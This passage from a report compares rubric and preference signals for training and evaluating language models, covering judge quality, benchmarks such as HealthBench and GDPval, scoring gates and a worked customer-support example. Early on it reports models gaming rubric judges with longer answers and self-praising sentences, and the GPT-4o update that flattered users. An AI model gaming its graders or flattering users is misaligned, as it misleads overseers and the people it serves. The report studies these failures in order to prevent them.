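The fixed human rubrics in that experiment raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly. This suggests that the model may have learned mainly to write longer responses.

Models have found other ways to exploit rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues cite a study in which models learned to praise their own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to mark the advice as relevant. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

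Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and use a tone that suits the context. When Rezaei and colleagues added this requirement to their human rubrics, the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but the length-adjusted rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%, almost exactly what the more elaborate OnlineRubrics method achieved.

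Training on approval has a different weakness, which is that it can make a model sycophantic. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its May 2 account, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. Its early view was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have caused the problem.

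The usual tests and a user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

A thumbs-up is an overall verdict on one answer, so the episode is evidence against relying on immediate approval but not against comparing answers side by side. The dog owner might well have given the warm answer a thumbs-up, since she wouldn't yet have known it was wrong. A rubric could have the same weakness if it rewarded reassurance but had no criterion about false reassurance.

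### How much depends on the judge

Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the format. Gunjal and colleagues repeated their training with judges of different sizes. Final scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 when the judge had a rubric and from 0.220 to 0.254 when it didn't. Rubrics raised the score with every judge, most of all with the smallest, but the best score without a rubric was slightly above the worst score with one.

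Xie and colleagues kept the rubrics the same and changed only the judge. Their model's score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with a small judge they had trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, and to 0.594 with a larger judge without that training. The gap of about 5 points between the two results is as large as RRD's advantage over preferences. When they checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, most of their disagreements with it concerned softer criteria such as completeness and clarity, so judge quality may matter most for those criteria.

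Judge quality therefore confounds comparisons between a rubric judge and a separately trained reward model, as in the checklist study and *Open Rubric System*. The problem is much smaller when one judge supplies both signals, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

### Which criteria gained most

Two of the studies report results by criterion. The table shows how many points checklist training gained over the reward model on FollowBench and how many points RRD gained over preferences on the medical conversations.

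| Criterion | Advantage of rubric training |
|---|---|
| Content constraints (FollowBench) | 13.6 |
| Situation constraints (FollowBench) | 5.3 |
| Style constraints (FollowBench) | 2.7 |
| Format constraints (FollowBench) | 1.3 |
| Completeness (medical) | 13.8 with Qwen, 13.1 with Llama |
| Accuracy (medical) | 8.2 with Qwen, 5.9 with Llama |
| Communication (medical) | 2.9 with both |

Rubrics improved what answers contain much more than how they are written. Format gained the least, even though it is easy to check. With ordinary rubrics instead of RRD, Llama scored 10.1 points higher on completeness than it did with preferences, but 5.8 points lower on communication. Qwen scored slightly higher on both with ordinary rubrics.

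These results favor rubrics for training a model to be accurate and complete, as long as the rubrics are good. Preference-trained reward models have a clear advantage only where the test is an overall preference, and length explains part of that advantage. For warmth or tone, there is too little evidence to favor either signal. The closest measures are the medical communication scores, which slightly favor RRD, and EQ-Bench, which slightly favors the reward model. Neither is based on readers' reports of whether an answer comforted them.

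## How working evaluations assign criteria to formats

An evaluation in regular use has to support a decision, such as whether a chatbot is safe enough to release or which of two models writes better reports. The choice of format often depends more on that decision than on whether the criteria are objective or subjective.

### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses rubrics throughout. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria cover communication as well as accuracy and completeness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI therefore used the same format for tone as for accuracy. Criteria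 written for one conversation can state what that patient needs to hear, and the total score measures how much of it an answer contains.

GPT-4.1 grades the answers in HealthBench, and its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as often as doctors agreed with one another. This is a modest standard, since the doctors disagreed on more than a fifth of verdicts. In a HealthBench total, an answer's strengths can make up for its failures, whereas *ClinConsensus* requires answers to reach a threshold.

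In 2026, developers report results on HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench. Its 525 cases come from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and its scores include a correction for answer length. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% at its launch in September, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

A test can be unfair even when its rubric is good. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional, found that 115 of the benchmark's 525 cases include a second message in which the user refines the question. OpenAI's reference code passes only the last message to the model, so a model can lose points for not using information it never received.

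### Experts' preferences in GDPval

OpenAI chose pairwise preferences for *GDPval*, a test of professional work with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). One task asks for a one-page plan showing where a touring band's microphones, amplifiers and monitors go on stage. Software could check some of the labels, but a technician has to look at the plan to tell whether a crew could use it.

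For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work by models and other professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues chose comparison because such work is hard to grade automatically and experts also consider structure, style and appearance. They add that using win rates sets no upper limit on the performance that can be measured, since a stronger opponent can replace the human professional.

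The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself. Each model also needed nearly 2,000 comparisons, which took over an hour each on average.

Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The gap in accuracy may be larger than five points. This estimate assumes that every pair has a correct winner, there are no ties, and errors are independent. Two experts who are each right with probability p then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. A grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, roughly seven points less often than the experts.

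The experts also wrote down their reasons, so the results show why models lost as well as which ones won. For Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the most common reason for losing was not following instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. A rubric would have provided similar information, but only about faults listed in advance.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, matched or beat the professionals 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which leaves little room for improvement against the same opponents. The company Artificial Analysis avoids this ceiling by comparing models with one another. Its version uses a panel of three model judges and reports Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points higher should win with probability

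1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. A ten-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of comparisons. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. Artificial Analysis no longer includes the test in its main index of model intelligence.

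### Public votes and alignment audits

On LMArena, visitors ask their own questions, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. LMArena can't write criteria for questions it hasn't seen, and it needs only the votes to rank the models. Its style control adjusts the ranking for features such as length and Markdown. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, has participants compare models on several measures in its *HUMAINE* evaluation, which preserves more information than one overall vote. It uses a model to judge secondary questions, such as whether the model being evaluated completed the task.

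Audits for deception or flattery need absolute scores. A preference judgment could show which of two transcripts is more deceptive, but a developer also needs to know whether either is deceptive at all. The same is true of flattery, even though it is quite subjective. In Anthropic's Petri, one model probes another over a long conversation, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviors such as deception. A related tool, Bloom, generates many scenarios to test one chosen behavior.

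### Both formats in one benchmark

AA-Briefcase comes close to following the rule of thumb. Its 91 tasks simulate long business projects in which a model must produce documents such as financial models and board presentations. Judges use yes-or-no checks for instructions, evidence and conclusions, and pairwise comparisons for the quality of the analysis and presentation. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), combining the two exposes work that looks polished but is wrong.

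Separate results show where each model is stronger. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the checks and on analysis but worse on presentation. Astra's overall rating was still about 90 points higher, which is equivalent to winning about 63% of comparisons between the two.

The overall rating leaves out some of the information in the checks. Artificial Analysis combines the formats by turning the rubric results into simulated matches between models, and a match doesn't show whether either model did well enough. At the launch in June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on the checks but passed every check on only 3% of tasks. Good presentation can also make up for failed checks in the overall rating.

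Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with a rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796. The judges are models from three companies, which reduces favoritism toward any one model family but doesn't ensure that they share a human reader's taste in presentations.

### Gates

A gate is a criterion that an answer must pass before its other merits count. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes several:

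| Evaluation | What earns a zero | How other work earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA, tasks in office software | Breaking something the model was supposed to leave intact | Share of objectives completed |
| FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software | Failing any essential check | Weighted rubric score |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, legal work | Any material hallucination | Share of three judges who pass every criterion |

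AutomationBench-AA uses only code to grade, because software can inspect the final state of the apps. FrontierCode adds a model judge because tests can't fully determine whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. PhysicianBench, which tests work with electronic health records, also combines the methods. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that a run succeeds only if the changes to the record pass a software check and the reasoning and documentation pass a rubric.

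Strict gates, which give credit only if an answer passes every criterion, magnify judges' errors. GDP.pdf, a test of answers about long documents, uses such a gate with about 13 criteria per task. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria an answer meets, and the errors are independent, a perfect answer will fail about 23% of the time (1 − 0.98¹³). A gate should therefore contain only a few essential criteria that can be checked reliably.

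Judges also need a way to report missing evidence. *Autorubric* lets them answer "cannot assess", after which the evaluator can skip the criterion, give it zero, give it partial credit or count it as failed. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for a correct refund, 3 for following company policy and 2 for warmth. If the judge has no copy of the policy and the answer passes the other two criteria, skipping the policy criterion produces a score of 5/5 = 100%, while giving it zero produces 5/8 = 63%.

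*Autorubric* skips such criteria by default in its experiments. That is reasonable for a minor quality, but if an answer must meet a criterion to pass, skipping that criterion lets the answer through unchecked, so a person should review the answer.

### Removing criteria that don't help

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, tested the effect of filtering criteria on a ranking of 16 models. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 yes-or-no criteria for 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, and three model judges applied them. The researchers then removed every criterion that

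- all 16 models passed;
- all 16 models failed;
- the two best models failed and the worst one passed; or
- received different verdicts when the same judge repeated the same evaluation.

This eliminated 34.9% of the criteria.

| | Overall score from 1 to 10 | All criteria | Filtered criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models given the same rank by the two judges who differed most | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
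| Average gap between neighboring models, out of 100 | 2.24 | 2.22 | 3.26 |
| Criterion verdicts on which all three judges agreed | not applicable | 87.6% | 83.8% |

Most of the improvement in agreement came from using criteria at all. Even with overall scores, the judges' rankings had an average correlation of 0.986, so the judges disagreed mostly about models that ranked close together.

Deleting criteria on which all the models get the same result widens the gaps between their scores without adding any information. If the 34.9% of criteria removed were all of this kind, every gap would widen by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.349) ≈ 1.54. The actual factor was 1.47, so deletion alone could explain the wider gaps.

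The filter for criteria that the best models failed also favors the existing ranking, and the researchers tested agreement on the same 16 models they used for filtering. *Prosa* compares judges with one another, so its results don't show that the final ranking matches people's opinions.

Filtering is riskier when the evaluator needs a pass mark. If all 16 models told the dog owner to call a vet, the criterion for that advice would not help rank them, so the filter would remove it. A later model could then omit the advice without losing a point.

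### Rules that a program applies

A judge may read a rule such as "dangerous advice limits the score to 1" and then fail to apply it. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) has a program apply such rules instead. A language model first turns the rubric into a graph, a kind of flowchart, without access to any answers. A model judge then gives a verdict on each criterion, and the program follows the graph to combine the verdicts. The graph can cap a score, exclude a result or reject an answer.

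In one example, the program combines factual accuracy and completeness, then applies a limit if the answer is unsafe. The program's graph can score one answer or compare two, and its record shows which rule determined the result.

The table compares the graph with a judge that gives one score based on a written rubric. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both cases.

| Dataset | Exact match with reference score: graph | Exact match: one score | Rank correlation: graph | Rank correlation: one score |
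|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to TruthfulQA | 50.1% | 43.3% | 0.659 | 0.623 |
| HelpSteer2 | 43.8% | 39.0% | 0.427 | 0.444 |
| Relevance of summaries | 33.3% | 32.7% | 0.386 | 0.424 |
| BiGGen, varied tasks | 44.5% | 43.5% | 0.591 | 0.588 |

The graph gave the exact reference score more often on every dataset, but it ranked answers less accurately on two of them. It may be more useful for deciding whether an answer reaches a fixed level than for choosing the best answer. The program checks only that a graph can run, not that it matches what the rubric's writer intended, so a person should review any graph used to make pass/fail decisions.

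### Four questions for each criterion

These examples and the earlier experiments suggest a procedure for choosing a format. It is a synthesis, and nobody has validated it as a standard. An evaluator asks four questions about each criterion:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can an accepted check settle the verdict? | Use code where possible, or give a judge the reference it needs. | Show judges examples of good and bad answers. |
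| Does a pass mark matter? | Judge each answer alone, and consider a gate. | A comparison may be enough. |
| Do informed people agree after seeing examples? | Test a model judge against them. | Clarify the criterion, or ask the people the answers are for. |
| Does someone need the reason for the verdict? | Require a quotation or a named fault. | Record only the verdict. |

An evaluation may need both formats. A company that wants to rank answers by warmth and reject rude ones needs a comparison for warmth and a separate yes-or-no check for rudeness. *Open Rubric System* divides criteria similarly when it produces training rewards.

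The Workday study of repeated verdicts recommends using code to check anything countable. *Autorubric* gives another reason to be careful with length. In its set of 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched 81% of the response-length labels but recognized only 14% of the answers labeled too long. Code can count words reliably, but a person still has to set the limit.

### A support assistant

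Suppose a store is choosing between two versions of a customer support assistant. One customer writes that the kettle she bought for her mother's birthday arrived cracked. The kettle cost $80 before a 10% discount, and she paid $6 for shipping. The store refunds the full amount paid for damaged goods, including shipping, so it owes her $80 × 0.9 + $6 = $78. The store doesn't know how quickly her bank will process the refund.

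The store wants the assistant to give the right amount, invent no policies, cover everything the customer needs, be honest about uncertainty and sound warm. The four questions lead to these provisional choices:

| Criterion | Does a check exist? | Does a pass mark matter? | Will people agree? | Is the reason needed? | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | Yes, the order record | Yes | Yes | Only the two amounts | Code, as a gate |
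| No invented policy | Yes, the policy document | Yes | Probably | Yes, the false claim | Yes or no for each policy claim, as a gate |
| Completeness | Partly, a list of required points | Yes | Probably | Yes, the missing point | Yes or no for each point |
| Honesty about uncertainty | Partly, a list of what the store doesn't know | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, the overconfident sentence | Yes or no, with a quotation |
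| Warmth | No | Only for excluding rude answers | Unknown | No | Pairwise comparison, in both orders |

To check for invented policies, the judge lists the answer's claims and looks for each one in the policy document. To check completeness, it looks for each required point in the answer. Here, the required points might be how much money the store will send, how it will send it, and whether the customer must return the kettle.

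Judging whether a reply is honest about uncertainty also takes preparation. Someone has to note in advance that the store can't promise when the money will arrive. The judge can then fail "You'll have the money on Friday" and pass "Most banks take a few days, but I can't say exactly when yours will show it."

Consider three possible answers:

| Answer | Refund | Policy | Other points | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
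| A | Offers $80 | Promises a free replacement under a "gift guarantee" that doesn't exist | Complete | Very warm |
| B | Offers $78 | Correct | Complete, with honest timing | Plain |
| C | Offers $78 | Correct | Complete, with honest timing | Says it is sorry that her mother's present arrived broken |

A fails the gates before anyone compares tone. A judge then compares B with C and will probably find C warmer. If people had compared all three answers without the order record or the policy, many would have chosen A. If only one answer passes the gates, it wins without a comparison. If none passes, the store should record a failure rather than pick the least bad answer.

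The store should also report the pass rate and the warmth results separately. If one version passes the gates for 90% of customers and the other for 80%, and their failures are unrelated, both versions pass for only 72%. The warmth comparison then leaves out the other 28%, who may include the customers with the hardest problems.

### How a pilot could change the plan

The store could first test this plan on a small sample. Suppose both versions answer 30 customers, producing 60 answers, and three experienced support workers judge them all. The figures below are invented to show how the results might change the plan. The last percentage in each row compares the planned code or model judge with the workers' majority verdict.

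| Criterion | Two workers agree | Code or judge agrees with workers | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 100% | 90% | Make the assistant put the amount in a fixed field |
| No invented policy | 96% | 93% | Don't rely on this judge as a gate |
| Completeness | 93% | 91% | None |
| Honesty about uncertainty | 67%, then 88% after seeing examples | 85% after seeing examples | Add the examples to the instructions |
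| Warmth | 77% | 73% | None yet |

The code's results differed from the workers' judgments on six refunds because the assistant promised "everything you paid" without giving a number. The criterion is still objective, and a small change to the assistant's output makes the check work.

The judge's high agreement with the workers on the policy criterion conceals a serious problem. The workers found invented policies in six of the 60 answers, and the judge flagged only two of those six. It still agreed with the workers on 56 answers because it raised no false alarms.

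The most important measure of a gate is the share of bad answers it catches, which here is one in three. The store could try a stronger judge, test it on answers with false policies inserted, and have people review the answers until the judge catches nearly all the bad ones.

The workers disagreed about honesty at first because some accepted "usually within five days" as an admission of uncertainty and others didn't. Agreement rose once examples settled whether such phrases counted. If it had stayed at 67%, the store could have split the criterion further or left those cases to a person.

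For warmth, the workers should also score each answer separately, so that the store can infer a preference from each worker's scores. Suppose two workers' inferred preferences match 60% of the time, with coin flips settling ties, while their direct comparisons match 77% of the time. Direct comparison would then seem worth the extra effort. But with only 30 pairs, the difference could be due to chance, so the store should repeat the test on new customers.

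If the inferred preferences also matched 77% of the time, the store should score warmth, because scoring takes fewer judgments than comparing when there are many versions, and scores can also identify cold answers. If both figures were close to 50%, neither format would produce a ranking the workers share. The store could then ask customers which answer they would rather receive and report how divided they are.
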